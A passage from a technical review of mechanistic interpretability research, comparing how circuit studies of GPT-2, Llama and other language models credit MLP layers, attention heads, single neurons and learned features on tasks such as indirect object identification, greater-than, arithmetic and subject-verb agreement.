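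High scores for the first layer (layer 0) are also weak evidence that it matters to a particular task, because its components get high credit on any prompt. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) traced credit through GPT-2 small with the attention weights and the neurons' activation levels held fixed. It compared IOI prompts with prompts that name three different people, so that no name repeats. Without the repetition, heads from the known circuit in layers 2 to 6 appeared among the traced inputs 30 to 70 percentage points less often, while components in layer 0 appeared almost as often as before.

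The "M" feature is more specific than that, since a different letter would presumably activate a different feature. But it identifies a token, which almost any task requires. These examples give no evidence that a later MLP does anything particular to induction or brackets.

### What the agreement leaves unmeasured

Wang and colleagues used corrupted prompts and ablations. Ge and colleagues used neither, yet found many of the same heads in similar roles. An artefact of patching alone would be unlikely to produce that match, so the agreement on heads gives some support to the head-level accounts.

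But the comparison would look the same even if half of the features in the IOI circuits came from MLPs in layers 5 to 8, because Wang and colleagues' circuit has nothing to match them with. Ge and colleagues could have counted the MLP features in each circuit, or removed those from layers 1 to 11 and measured how much of the score for "Mary" remained, but they report neither. The second test would need to recalculate the attention weights, or it would miss any effect the MLPs have on the result by changing where the name movers attend.

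The IOI test in *Every Component Is a Lookup* has the same gap. The paper's graph includes MLPs, but the test ranks only attention heads from layer 1 upwards. Among those heads, the S-inhibition heads have a median rank of 1 as inputs to the name movers' queries and appear every time. Duplicate token and induction heads rank 1 and 2 as inputs to the S-inhibition heads' values. This supports the known connections between heads, but an MLP could have outranked all of these heads without affecting the result.

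Transcoder errors may also hide some MLP computation. Ge and colleagues drop whatever the transcoders and autoencoders fail to reconstruct, because nobody can interpret it. The transcoder for the first MLP explains 94% of the variance in that layer's output, but those for layers 4 to 8 explain only 73–74%. The autoencoders for the attention outputs in layers 4 to 8 explain slightly more, 75–82%. Layers 5 to 8 contain the induction and S-inhibition heads, so the circuits are least complete for MLPs in the layers where an overlooked role in IOI would be most interesting. However, variance is only a rough guide to how much relevant computation is missing, since the unexplained quarter may have nothing to do with names.

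### Later graphs of the same behaviours

Recent studies have not filled this gap. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) traced ten graphs in GPT-2 for IOI, greater-than and two other tasks to measure how many heads carry each edge between features. They used cross-layer transcoders, whose features read from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of later ones. After they fine-tuned GPT-2 to attend to fewer tokens, 3.4 times fewer heads on average accounted for 90% of an edge. They don't report an MLP share, and counting nodes wouldn't provide one, because these graphs represent the computation between input and output almost entirely with MLP features.

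*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) traced induction in a two-layer model, using transcoders for the MLPs and similarly sparse units for attention. It reports a clear induction circuit but little else of interest involving transcoder features, and attributes the lack of other findings to the model's limited abilities.

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026), which did not use transcoders, gives MLPs a larger role. It traced a circuit in a small transformer that learns how often one state follows another in a sequence. In the usual account of induction, the first attention layer feeds the second directly. In this model, the first attention layer and the current state both feed the first MLP, whose output then goes into the second attention layer's queries and keys. This doesn't show that GPT-2 also has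 an MLP in the middle of its induction circuit, but it's a good reason to test for one.

### Features that accompany IOI errors

Circuits that explain correct answers may still omit the causes of wrong ones. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) looked for features that distinguish GPT-2 small's failures on IOI from its successes. They ran 300 prompts and passed the residual stream at the input to layer 8 through a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features. The feature most strongly correlated with failure, which had an automatic label about cryptographic keys, had an average activation of 10.28 on failed prompts and 0.18 on successful ones.

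The explanation was simpler. The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts in which the object that changed hands was "the keys", but on only 19 of the other 255. Moghadasi and Ghaderi averaged each feature over the last three tokens, which include "keys" in a prompt ending "gave the keys to". A feature that only marked this word would therefore have ranked near the top.

They then tested whether the feature caused the failures. Removing it reduced the model's correct answers from three to two out of 45. A classifier predicted failure equally well from the raw residual stream and from the top 100 features. Across five random samples of prompts, the failure rate for "the keys" stayed between 75% and 93%, but this feature ranked first in only one. So the word does affect the failure rate, but the feature is just one of several that accompany it.

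Their scoring also complicates any comparison with the known circuit. They counted a prompt as a success only if the first word the model generated was the right name, so continuing "gave the keys to" with "the" would be a failure even if the model gave "Mary" a higher probability than "John". This may be why they found an accuracy of 79.7%, while Wang and colleagues found that the model ranked the right name above the repeated one 99.3% of the time.

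The audit provides little evidence about MLPs because Moghadasi and Ghaderi did not trace where the features came from. A feature at the input to layer 8 could come from the embeddings or from any of the eight attention layers and eight MLPs before it.

In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) studied a narrower kind of error, in which GPT-2 small scores the repeated name above the correct one, as it did on 884 of 100,000 prompts. In a separate test on 26,000 prompts, Wang and colleagues' circuit matched the full model on 99.3% of the model's correct answers but only 14.2% of its errors. Adding back 63 combinations of head and token position raised the match on errors to 75.1% and lowered the match on correct answers by less than half a percentage point. Random additions of the same kind raised the match on errors to at most 41.3%.

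The object matters for these errors too. For the 137 errors that the larger circuit newly reproduced, Zhang and colleagues replaced what the added heads read from the object with what they would have read from "snack". This restored the right name in 107 cases, but 68 of those corrections disappeared when the S-inhibition heads' outputs were held at their original values. The object therefore seems to cause errors partly by changing the signal that normally steers the name movers away from "John". This result fits the head-level account but shows that it was incomplete.

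They also traced some errors to five heads in the first layer. These heads change how the model represents the right name, and later MLPs transform the result before the name movers use it as a key. Restoring only those keys reproduced 35 of the 137 errors. This is the most direct sign in these studies that MLPs between the heads affect which name wins. But all the MLPs ran normally in every version of the circuit, so the experiment can't separate their contribution from that of the five heads.

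## Do whole-layer MLP nodes always hide MLP computation?

Keeping each MLP layer whole doesn't always produce an explanation centred on attention. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) searched the usual 144 heads and 12 MLP layers of GPT-2 small and concluded that MLPs perform the central step. Heads made up 92% of the candidate nodes, so the node counts alone don't determine the result.

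### How the search reached the MLPs

Copying can't solve the greater-than task. If the war began in 1732, the answer isn't in the prompt and the obvious number to copy, 32, is wrong. Hanna and colleagues measured success by the probability difference. If $s$ is the two-digit start year and $p_y$ is the probability that the model gives to end year $y$, this is

$$\text{PD} = \sum_{y > s} p_y - \sum_{y \le s} p_y$$

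GPT-2 small averaged 81.7% over 10,000 prompts. In the corrupted prompts, the last two digits of the start year were changed to 01. An MLP that normally raises the scores of years after 32 then raises the scores of years after 01, many of which are wrong.

They used path patching but, unlike Wang and colleagues, treated each MLP as a separate node, so the direct path from MLP 10 to the output doesn't go through MLP 11.

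MLPs 8 to 11 (the last four layers, counting from zero) had the largest direct effects on the output, along with head 9.1. An MLP at the end of the prompt can't look back at the start year, so some head had to bring it there. Tracing the inputs of MLPs 8 and 9 led to seven heads in layers 5 to 9, which attend from the final token to the start year. (Haklay and colleagues include an eighth, 6.1, in their list of the circuit's components.)

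Multiplying a component's output by the model's last matrix shows which tokens it favours. The heads raise the start year itself, more than any other token in the vocabulary. MLPs 9 and 10 raise the years after it, and MLP 11 raises roughly the first 50 of those years. MLP 8 has no such pattern. Patching its direct and indirect paths separately showed why:

| Patched MLP | Drop in performance through the direct path to the output | Drop through later MLPs |
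|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14% | 39% |
| 9 | 28% | 32% |
| 10 | 56% | 16% |

MLP 8 mostly prepares the input of later MLPs, and a search that scored only direct effects would have underrated it.

To test the circuit, Hanna and colleagues sent the normal prompt only along the circuit's paths and the 01 prompt everywhere else. The probability difference was 72.7%, which they report as 89.5% of the original. When they swapped the two prompts, it fell to −36.6%, meaning the model gave more probability to invalid years than to valid ones.

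The seven heads received normal input in the first test, so the score of 89.5% still depended on every earlier layer, much as the IOI circuit depended on MLPs it didn't list. Hanna and colleagues then traced those earlier layers. The content the heads copy comes mostly from MLPs 0 to 3 and three heads in the first layer. A circuit extended to include them scored 71.5%, although the heads' queries still received normal input. The extended circuit contains eight of the model's 12 MLP layers, all shown in the diagram.

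Chen and colleagues, in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, rechecked some of these connections without patching, by tracing how much each component contributes to the next. MLP 8 was the largest contributor to MLP 9. Results were mixed for the six heads that supposedly feed MLP 8. With first-layer components excluded, the best of the six ranked 2nd among 60 candidates, compared with about 9th expected for the best of six random picks, but head 8.8 ranked only 31st. Overall, this is moderately good evidence for the circuit. Head 8.8's low rank is only weak evidence against its role, because a low contribution doesn't rule out a causal effect.

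### Why no single neuron computes greater-than

To find out how MLP 10 raises the logits of later years, Hanna and colleagues patched each of its 3,072 neurons and measured the neuron's direct effect. Most had almost no effect on the task, and none of the important ones computed greater-than on its own.

The architecture explains why. The contribution of neuron $i$ to the logit of end year $y$ is

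$$C_i(s, y) = n_i(s)\, u_i(y)$$

Here $n_i(s)$ is the neuron's activation when the start year is $s$, and $u_i(y)$ is the fixed amount by which one unit of activation changes the logit of $y$. The start year can change the strength of the neuron's effect but not its pattern across years. Suppose a neuron raises the logits of years 60 to 99. This helps if the war starts in 1732, but if the war starts in 1775, the neuron also raises 60 to 75, which are wrong. Another neuron, active only for late start years, could lower those logits. Producing an exact step at every start year would take nearly a hundred neurons, because each start year needs its own cutoff, but a rough version needs far fewer.

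The real neurons look much like this. The fourth most important one always favours later years, and the tenth disfavours every year when the start year is in the last decade or so of the century. The sum of the top ten roughly computes greater-than, and the sum of the top 100 or 200 has a clearer cutoff. "Computes greater-than" therefore describes MLP 10 better than it describes any single neuron inside it. A neuron-level graph without the sums would contain the right neurons but could easily miss what they compute together.

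### Features against neurons in the same layer

Dunefsky and colleagues revisited MLP 10 with a transcoder to see whether features give a shorter description. They first traced one prompt and found that features in MLP 10 received their input through head 9.1, as in the earlier circuit. Then they ran 100 prompts, one for each two-digit start year, and ranked the layer's features and neurons by how much their activations varied. For each $k$ from 1 to 100, they kept the top $k$ units, set the rest to zero and measured the probability difference.

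Features did better than the same number of neurons for every $k$ below 24. The 24th feature raised all the years about equally, and performance dropped sharply when it was added. Without that feature, a handful of features recovered most of the original performance, and it took many more neurons to match them. The most variable features are also simple to interpret, since each responds to start years in a certain range and raises the years that follow.

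The comparison probably favors features somewhat. Dunefsky and colleagues identified the bad feature only after seeing the drop, and they didn't search for a harmful neuron in the same way. Ranking by variance may also favor features, because a neuron can vary a lot without affecting the answer. Hanna and colleagues had ranked neurons by their effect on the task, and ten neurons chosen that way would be a stronger baseline.

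Zero ablation also makes MLP 10 look less important. All the scores that Dunefsky and colleagues plot, including the one for a model without MLP 10, lie roughly between 0.65 and 0.85, so removing the layer lowers performance by at most about a quarter. Hanna and colleagues found a 56% drop from corrupting its direct path alone. Corruption probably lowers performance more because an MLP given the 01 prompt actively promotes wrong years instead of just contributing nothing.

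### A greater-than circuit made only of heads

In *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, O'Neill and Bui (2024) found a greater-than circuit with 29 heads and no MLPs in GPT-2 small. Several of the heads are in layers 10 and 11, where the earlier circuit has only MLPs.

O'Neill and Bui's circuit could not have included MLPs, because they trained their autoencoder only on the outputs of the 144 heads, averaged over token positions. For each head, they recorded the single most active feature on each prompt. A head entered the circuit if enough of its features appeared on prompts that fit the task but never on prompts that didn't. The graph had finer units than usual for attention but none for MLPs. O'Neill and Bui recognise this problem and suggest that the late heads may only appear to do work that MLPs mostly do.

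Their choice of prompts adds another difficulty. A prompt that fits the task is "The AI war lasted from 2024 to 20", and its counterpart ends in "19" instead. Both have the same start year, so a head can distinguish them by the change of century alone, without comparing 24 with another number.

O'Neill and Bui then tested the circuit by corrupting heads outside it:

| Heads left uncorrupted | Probability difference |
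|---|---|
| All 144 | 76.96% |
| The 29 heads in their circuit | 76.54% |
| Nine heads from the earlier circuit | 71.30% |
| 29 random heads outside their circuit | −37.91% |
| None | −40.32% |

Corrupting the heads destroys performance and restoring 29 of them brings it back, but this doesn't show that attention does the whole task, because the researchers never corrupted the MLPs directly. Each MLP recomputed its output from whatever the heads supplied, and if the heads pass on a start year of 01, an MLP that compares years perfectly will still give the wrong answer. The last row of the table also helps interpret the earlier result of −36.6%, since corrupting Hanna and colleagues' circuit did almost as much damage as corrupting every head in the model, although the two studies used different sets of prompts.

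The nine heads from the earlier circuit recovered most of the performance with the MLPs running, so the late heads can add little that the task needs. The 29-head circuit scored about five points higher, but it also contains many other heads, and scores on single prompts varied by almost 30 points.

Recent work still sometimes describes the greater-than task in terms of heads alone. *What Survives Distillation?* (2026) lists six heads and calls head 9.1 the "comparison head", although in Hanna and colleagues' account this head brings the start year to MLPs that do the comparing. The 2026 paper reports that DistilGPT-2, a six-layer model trained to imitate GPT-2, retains 87.7% of the greater-than performance. DistilGPT-2 has no layers 9 to 11, so it lacks the heads that supposedly do the comparison. One of its earlier heads could have taken over, but its MLPs are at least as good a candidate.

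### Factual recall

MLPs are also prominent in the usual account of how language models recall facts, such as the country a city is in. In this account, the model stores the association mainly in early MLPs, at the last token of the subject's name. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) traces the account to Meng and colleagues (2022) and Geva and colleagues (2023). The experiments that Choe and colleagues built on this work treated each attention layer, like each MLP layer, as a single unit, so they didn't compare small heads with large MLP layers.

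Choe and colleagues tested 17 models by adding noise to the subject's embedding, which lowers the probability of the correct answer. They then restored one layer's attention or MLP output at a time and measured how much of that probability returned. In most GPT-2 and Llama models, restoring early MLP outputs recovered the most probability. In Qwen-family models, restoring early attention outputs also had large effects.

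Their next test points back to MLPs. They restored the model's internal state but kept one attention or MLP output at its noisy value, choosing the layer where the earlier effects were most concentrated:

| Model | Restored effect lost without the MLP | Restored effect lost without attention |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 70% | 31% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 89% | 11% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 84% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 84% | 0% |

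Choe and colleagues attribute the low figures for attention to information bypassing the blocked layer. They rely instead on a third test, which zeroes the attention or MLP outputs of five consecutive layers at the subject's last token. In this test, blocking early attention reduced the number of relevant words among Qwen's top 50 predictions, and they conclude that Qwen models store much of their factual knowledge in attention.

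The third test shows that Qwen needs early attention, but it doesn't show that early attention stores facts. Names often span several tokens, and attention has to combine them before any MLP can retrieve facts about the right person or place. Blocking that step would ruin recall even if every fact were in the MLPs. Choe and colleagues raise tokenization as a possible cause of the difference. The result also varies within model families, since Llama 3.2 3B depended on early attention in this test and Llama 3.1 8B on early MLPs.

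The transformer architecture doesn't determine whether MLPs or attention heads select the right fact. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) constructs one network that selects it with an MLP and uniform attention, and another that uses one attention head per type of fact and no MLP.

### Arithmetic, from layers to neurons

In *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) also kept attention layers whole. They asked models questions such as "How much is 11 plus 17?" and replaced one layer's output with the same layer's output from a question with different numbers. In the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, the largest effects at the final token came from attention in layers 11 to 18 and MLPs around layer 20.

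To help separate the roles of attention and MLPs, Stolfo and colleagues chose pairs of questions with different numbers but the same answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. On these pairs, a layer that carries the numbers should still have an effect, but one that carries only the answer should not. In GPT-J, the MLPs in the second half of the model at the final token accounted for 40.2% of the total effect of all MLPs on ordinary pairs, but only 4.4% on pairs with the same answer. The pattern for attention barely changed. Attention therefore seems to deliver the numbers, which the late MLPs turn into a result. The figures were similar for Pythia 2.8B and LLaMA 7B.

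These whole-layer comparisons avoid the unequal division between heads and MLPs, so they can't show its effect. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) searched single heads and whole MLP layers, which makes their results more useful for that question. Heads were 97% of the candidates in their main model, Llama 3 8B, which has 1,024 heads and 32 MLP layers. But patching MLP layers affected the answer more than patching heads, and only a few heads mattered. This comparison favors MLPs because a whole layer is larger than one head, but a separate test also points to the MLPs. A linear classifier could recover the answer at the final position only from layer 16 onward, where the circuit contains no heads. The full circuit had a faithfulness of 0.96.

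Nikankin and colleagues then divided those later MLPs into neurons. About 200 per layer, or roughly 1.5%, were enough to keep the circuit's faithfulness high. Many of these neurons follow simple rules. For example, one in layer 24 is active on subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. Others respond to even operands or to operands in a certain range. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the selected neurons to at least one such rule. A match required a 60% overlap between the prompts that activated the neuron and those that fit the rule.

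The researchers call this mechanism a "bag of heuristics". Several rules together favour the right answer, and no single neuron does the whole calculation. For 226 − 68, a rule about the size of the answer and another about whether the operands are even might each raise the score of 158 a little.

This description predicts effects that a whole-layer account can't. Removing all the neurons for one rule should reduce accuracy more on prompts that fit the rule than on prompts that don't, and on average it did. Accuracy on the matching prompts fell by 29 percentage points from about 95%, so other rules must still have supported most of the answers. Nikankin and colleagues also chose neurons for each prompt from all the rules that applied to it. Removing these neurons reduced accuracy far more than removing the same number from unrelated rules.

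The neurons also help to explain the model's mistakes. Prompts that the model got wrong had slightly more matching neurons than those it got right, so a simple shortage of rules can't be the cause. But the matching neurons added less to the correct answer's logit when the model was wrong.

### When a whole layer is enough

The IOI search excluded MLPs from the start, but the task itself also differs from greater-than and arithmetic. In IOI, the answer is in the prompt, so a head can finish the task by copying it, whereas a comparison or a sum has to produce a number that may not be in the prompt. Stolfo and colleagues tested GPT-J on a task closer to copying, in which it read how many of two kinds of object Paul had and reported one of the numbers. The late MLPs' share of the total MLP effect was 8.7%, compared with 40.2% for arithmetic. That share doesn't measure attention, but it suggests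 that some circuits centre on heads because of the task and not because of how researchers divide the model.

Whole-layer nodes work well for locating MLP computation when the neurons in a layer push the output in the same direction overall, as they do in MLP 10. The paired prompts must also differ in what the layer is supposed to compute. If both prompts in each pair had had the same answer, the late arithmetic MLPs would have looked unimportant.

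Whole-layer nodes are much less useful for choosing between explanations of how a layer works. Hanna and colleagues asked whether GPT-2 compares years using a general representation of number or looks up memorised lists of valid years. The inputs to MLPs 8 to 11 are neatly ordered by start year, which seems to favour a general representation. But removing the dimensions that show this order had little effect, and erasing all linearly readable information about the year from the heads' output lowered the probability difference only from 81.7% to 64.7%. The same circuit is also active when it shouldn't be. Given "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", the model still predicts a later year. The whole-layer circuit shows where this mistake comes from, but it can't show whether the MLPs are applying a number rule or a memorised list, and in this case examining ten neurons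 didn't either.

These successes are also subject to a selection effect. Researchers looked inside the MLP layers that had already scored well as whole layers, so they would have missed a layer whose neurons cancelled each other out. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) partially checks this by ranking 9,208 small MLP units from all of GPT-2 small's layers on the greater-than task. The best unit in layer 6, which Hanna and colleagues' circuit omits, ranked 108th, within the top 1.2%. An AI model labelled the units from ordinary text, and its labels for the top three in layer 6 were "measure/unit", "punctuation/function" and "mixed lexical". The best unit in layer 10 ranked 32nd and was labelled "numeric/year". On this evidence, the whole-layer search missed some active units in layer 6, but they probably don't do the comparison.

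## Which unit should replace a whole MLP layer?

A researcher who opens an MLP layer has to decide what to count inside it. The obvious unit is the hidden neuron, measured after the nonlinearity. Some studies instead count output coordinates, the individual numbers that the layer adds to the residual stream, and others count learned features. In Llama 3.1 8B, the three units compare as follows:

| Unit | Number per layer | What the division loses |
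|---|---|---|
| Hidden neuron | 14,336 | Nothing |
| Output coordinate | 4,096 | Nothing |
| Feature from a sparse autoencoder eight times as wide as the stream | 32,768 | Whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct |

### Why the nonlinearity favours hidden neurons

Output coordinates are arbitrary. If we rotate the residual stream and adjust every layer's weights to read from and write to the rotated stream, the model gives the same logits on every prompt, but all its output coordinates change. This works even with Llama's normalisation, because we can first absorb its fixed scales into the next matrix, and the remaining step divides by the vector's overall size, which a rotation preserves. A circuit made of output coordinates could therefore look completely different in two models that do the same computation.

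Hidden neurons can't be rotated without changing what the model computes, because the nonlinearity acts on each one separately. For example, in a layer with two neurons, the ReLU function, which sets negative numbers to zero, turns the inputs (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating the inputs by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* calls hidden neurons a "privileged basis" for this reason, a term it takes from Elhage and colleagues. A privileged basis doesn't guarantee that each neuron has a simple meaning.

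The same argument applies inside an attention head. There is no nonlinearity between a head's value and output matrices, so one can rotate its channels without changing the model's output. The head channels that Haider and colleagues pruned are therefore a less natural unit than the whole head, which computes its own attention weights. Whole heads and single hidden neurons are a reasonable pair of units, although a head is much larger than a neuron.

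CircuitKIT's default "MLP neurons" are residual-stream coordinates. Seth and colleagues acknowledge that most researchers use the term for hidden neurons, which the library offers through its `post_act` setting. Two studies using the library could therefore both report "neuron-level" circuits even though one measured residual-stream coordinates and the other measured hidden neurons.

### Subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B

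*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* measured how much the choice of unit matters on a subject-verb agreement task. In one of the four sentence types, "The secretaries near the cars" should continue with "have", while the corrupted prompt, "The secretary near the cars", should continue with "has". The simplest type is just a subject, such as "The parents", and the other two contain a relative clause.

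For each sentence type, the researchers scored nodes on 300 pairs of prompts and tested the resulting circuit on 40 others, using the logit difference between the two verb forms. They did this for several kinds of node, including hidden neurons, output coordinates and autoencoder features. Each time, they kept the highest-scoring nodes and replaced all others of that kind with their averages over the dataset. A neuron at two token positions counts as two nodes.

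The first comparison used integrated gradients to score nodes, which here meant averaging the gradient over ten points between the corrupted and clean activations. Circuits of hidden neurons were about 100 times smaller than equally faithful circuits of output coordinates. The ratio was similar in Google's Gemma 2 2B.

The way neurons write to the residual stream helps explain the ratio. A single active neuron adds a vector that is generally nonzero in all 4,096 coordinates. To preserve that neuron's contribution, a circuit of output coordinates has to keep a large share of them, which also keeps what thousands of other neurons wrote to those coordinates.

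The unit also affects where in the model the computation appears to happen. The top-scoring output coordinates were concentrated in the last two layers, whereas the top hidden neurons were spread more evenly. A researcher who looked only at output coordinates might conclude that MLPs do little for agreement before the last two layers.

### How RelP scores a neuron

With integrated gradients, hidden neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than autoencoder features. Changing the scoring method closed the gap. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, describe the method, whose full name is relevance patching. It works like attribution patching but replaces the ordinary gradient with one that treats parts of the model as constants:

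| Part of the model | What it computes | How RelP treats it |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | $x_i / r(x)$ | Holds the divisor $r(x)$ constant |
| SiLU nonlinearity | $x\,\sigma(x)$ | Holds $\sigma(x)$ constant |
| Attention | $\sum_j A_{ij} v_j$ | Holds the attention weights $A_{ij}$ constant |
| Gated multiplication | $g(x)\,u(x)$ | Halves the gradient |

The last rule halves the gradient because each hidden activation in Llama is the product of two values computed from the same input. If the values are 3 and 2, their product is 6. Multiplying each value by its gradient gives 6 both times, for a total of 12. Halving the gradient brings the total back to 6, so credit doesn't double every time it passes through an MLP.

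These rules affect only the scores. The researchers tested every circuit on the original model, so badly chosen neurons would have given low faithfulness. With RelP, about 200 hidden neurons gave near-perfect faithfulness on average across the four sentence types. Ablating those 200 alone was about as damaging as ablating every MLP neuron. "The secretaries near the cars" has six tokens, including the start marker, so it has about 2.75 million neuron-position pairs, and 200 is less than 0.01% of them. Hidden neurons also gave the smallest circuits when the researchers scored nodes without corrupted prompts, and when they replaced the ablated neurons with zeros instead of averages.

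Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared attribution patching and RelP with true patching effects on 100 pairs of IOI prompts in eight models. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the true effects was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. RelP improved the correlation less for attention outputs. Ranking this model's heads and MLP layers by attribution patching could therefore have placed the MLPs far too high or too low. Much of the error may come from the first MLP, where Nanda had already found the estimates unreliable.

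RelP's advantage is less clear for larger nodes. On Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, which uses attention heads and whole MLP layers as nodes, RelP's circuits in Llama 3.1 deviated from perfect faithfulness by 0.08 on average, as did those from attribution patching.

RelP holds attention weights constant, so a neuron's score leaves out its effect on where heads attend. This did little harm on agreement, since the selected neurons worked well when the model recomputed its attention weights. On IOI, it could underestimate any MLP neuron that helps redirect the name movers' attention.

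### Neurons against learned features

Much of the reputation of learned features for compact circuits comes from *Sparse Feature Circuits* by Marks and colleagues, which used autoencoder features of attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream as nodes. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues repeated the agreement experiment with the same autoencoders in Pythia-70M, a small model. About 100 features explained most of the behaviour, while explaining half of it took about 1,500 neurons.

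However, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports that the "neurons" earlier comparisons used as a baseline for learned features were MLP outputs, not hidden neurons. The contrast between 100 and 1,500 therefore shows that features are more compact than an arbitrary set of coordinates, but not whether they are more compact than hidden neurons. In Llama 3.1 8B, hidden neurons scored with RelP matched the autoencoder features. In two Gemma 2 models, hidden neurons came close even without RelP, and a wider autoencoder made little difference.

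The comparison favored the features in one respect, because the researchers let a circuit include an autoencoder's whole reconstruction error at one location as a single node, which can contain far more information than one feature. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found that removing the error nodes in the residual stream severely damaged performance, while removing those for attention and MLP outputs did less harm. Hidden neurons leave no reconstruction error, so they matched the features without such nodes.

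The test did not include transcoder features, which may still be more compact on some tasks, as Dunefsky and colleagues found for greater-than.

### What attention does during the test

When hidden neurons were the nodes, the researchers replaced only hidden neurons with averages, and every attention head continued to compute its output from whatever input it received. The experiment therefore identified 200 neurons that, together with all the model's heads, are enough to select the right verb form. It doesn't show that attention matters less than MLPs.

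The faithfulness score can't show this either, because it subtracts what the model achieves with every MLP neuron set to its average and attention still running. If the full model's logit difference were 4 and this ablated model's were 1, a neuron circuit that reached 4 would have a faithfulness of 1, although its neurons would account for only 3 of the 4 units.

The task also requires heads. The clean and corrupted versions of "The secretaries near the cars" differ only in the subject, so neurons at "cars" can respond to that difference only if a head has carried it there. In a 500-node circuit for this sentence type, the researchers found neurons for noun number in middle layers at "secretaries" and "near", and neurons for verb number in very late layers at "cars". Attention has to connect the two groups, but the circuit lists no heads. They are implicit in the connections between neurons,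 just as MLPs are implicit in the arrows between heads in Wang and colleagues' IOI diagram.

The same experiments also tested attention outputs as nodes, though the study plots those results without stating a circuit size in the text. On prompts without corrupted partners, it reports that hidden neurons needed considerably smaller circuits than the other node types, including attention outputs. But those attention nodes were coordinates of a layer's output summed over all its heads, so they are as arbitrary as MLP output coordinates. Their top scores were also concentrated in a few layers. A circuit of whole heads would probably be much smaller, but the study doesn't report one.

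### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

The agreement result shows that a small set of neurons can control a behaviour. To see whether such a set could also explain a behaviour, the researchers asked the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The model has to connect Dallas to Texas and Texas to Austin. Anthropic researchers had earlier used cross-layer transcoders to trace how a different model answered the same question.

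RelP found 257 neurons that each contributed at least 0.5% of the combined score of the five most likely next tokens. The researchers picked 23 of these with meaningful automatic descriptions and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The groups match those in the Anthropic work.

They then tested each group by multiplying its activations by a number between −4 and 4. Every group except "state" could change the model's top answer in the expected way. Suppressing the "Texas" neurons, for example, made the model name the capital of another state. They also scaled a single "say a capital" neuron in layer 23 on 50 similar questions. In most cases, this could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas".

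These are good tests of whether the groups influence the answer, and the single-neuron result is especially strong because it held across many questions. They don't show that the 23 neurons, or even all 257, are enough to produce it. The researchers chose the 23 because their descriptions fitted, which leaves 234 influential neurons unexplained. The circuit again includes no attention heads, although some head must bring information about Dallas to the end of the prompt.

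The researchers also removed 12 neurons from these circuits by hand, because those neurons appeared in every dataset and at many positions. Whole MLP layers that belong to every circuit raise the same problem on a larger scale. Leaving the neurons out makes the diagram more informative, but the model may still depend on them.

### Neuron groups that recur across prompts

A later study suggests these 12 were not an arbitrary choice. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked for groups of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B without choosing a task first. They called a neuron "always on" if it ranked among the top five in its layer on more than 20% of prompts. They name four of these neurons in one worked example, and three are on the hand-made list.

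Their search had four steps:

1. On each of ten million prompts, mostly from Wikipedia and from educational and mathematical web pages, they scored MLP neurons at the final token and kept the top five in each layer.
2. They linked pairs of neurons that appeared together much more often than their individual frequencies would predict.
3. A clustering algorithm divided the resulting network into groups, called communities, of at most 128 neurons.
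4. They tested the communities on about ten million new prompts by setting neurons to zero and measuring the KL divergence from the model's normal prediction.

A community had to pass three tests within the same set of layers to count as explaining a prompt. Removing the community had to change the prediction substantially. Removing all MLP neurons in those layers except the always-on ones also had to change it substantially. Keeping only the community and the always-on neurons in those layers had to leave the prediction nearly unchanged.

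A community explained the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of the new prompts, at least four layers on 8.7%, and at least twelve on 3.3%. Some of these successes are due to chance, because many communities and sets of layers are tested on each prompt. In a smaller run, real communities covered 9.9% of prompts, compared with about 3% for communities with shuffled members.

One community has six neurons, each in a different layer, that make the model continue the article "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. On 8,000 prompts ending in "an", the results were:

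| MLP neurons removed in the six layers | Median KL divergence |
|---|---|
| The six community neurons | 4.99 |
| All 86,016 except four always-on neurons | 3.15 |
| All except the six and the four | 0.053 |

Removing six neurons changed the prediction more than removing nearly all the neurons in those layers. Other neurons in the same layers may cancel the effect of the six. The result doesn't prove this, because KL divergence, which measures the change in prediction, also depends on how confident the damaged model is in its new answer.

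The six neurons can also substitute for one another. With the other neurons in these layers removed, taking away any one of the six left the average divergence between 0.06 and 0.07, about the same as with all six present. Taking away all six raised it to 4.56. A search that ablated single neurons in this setting would have found none of them, so finer nodes don't solve the problem of redundancy between layers.

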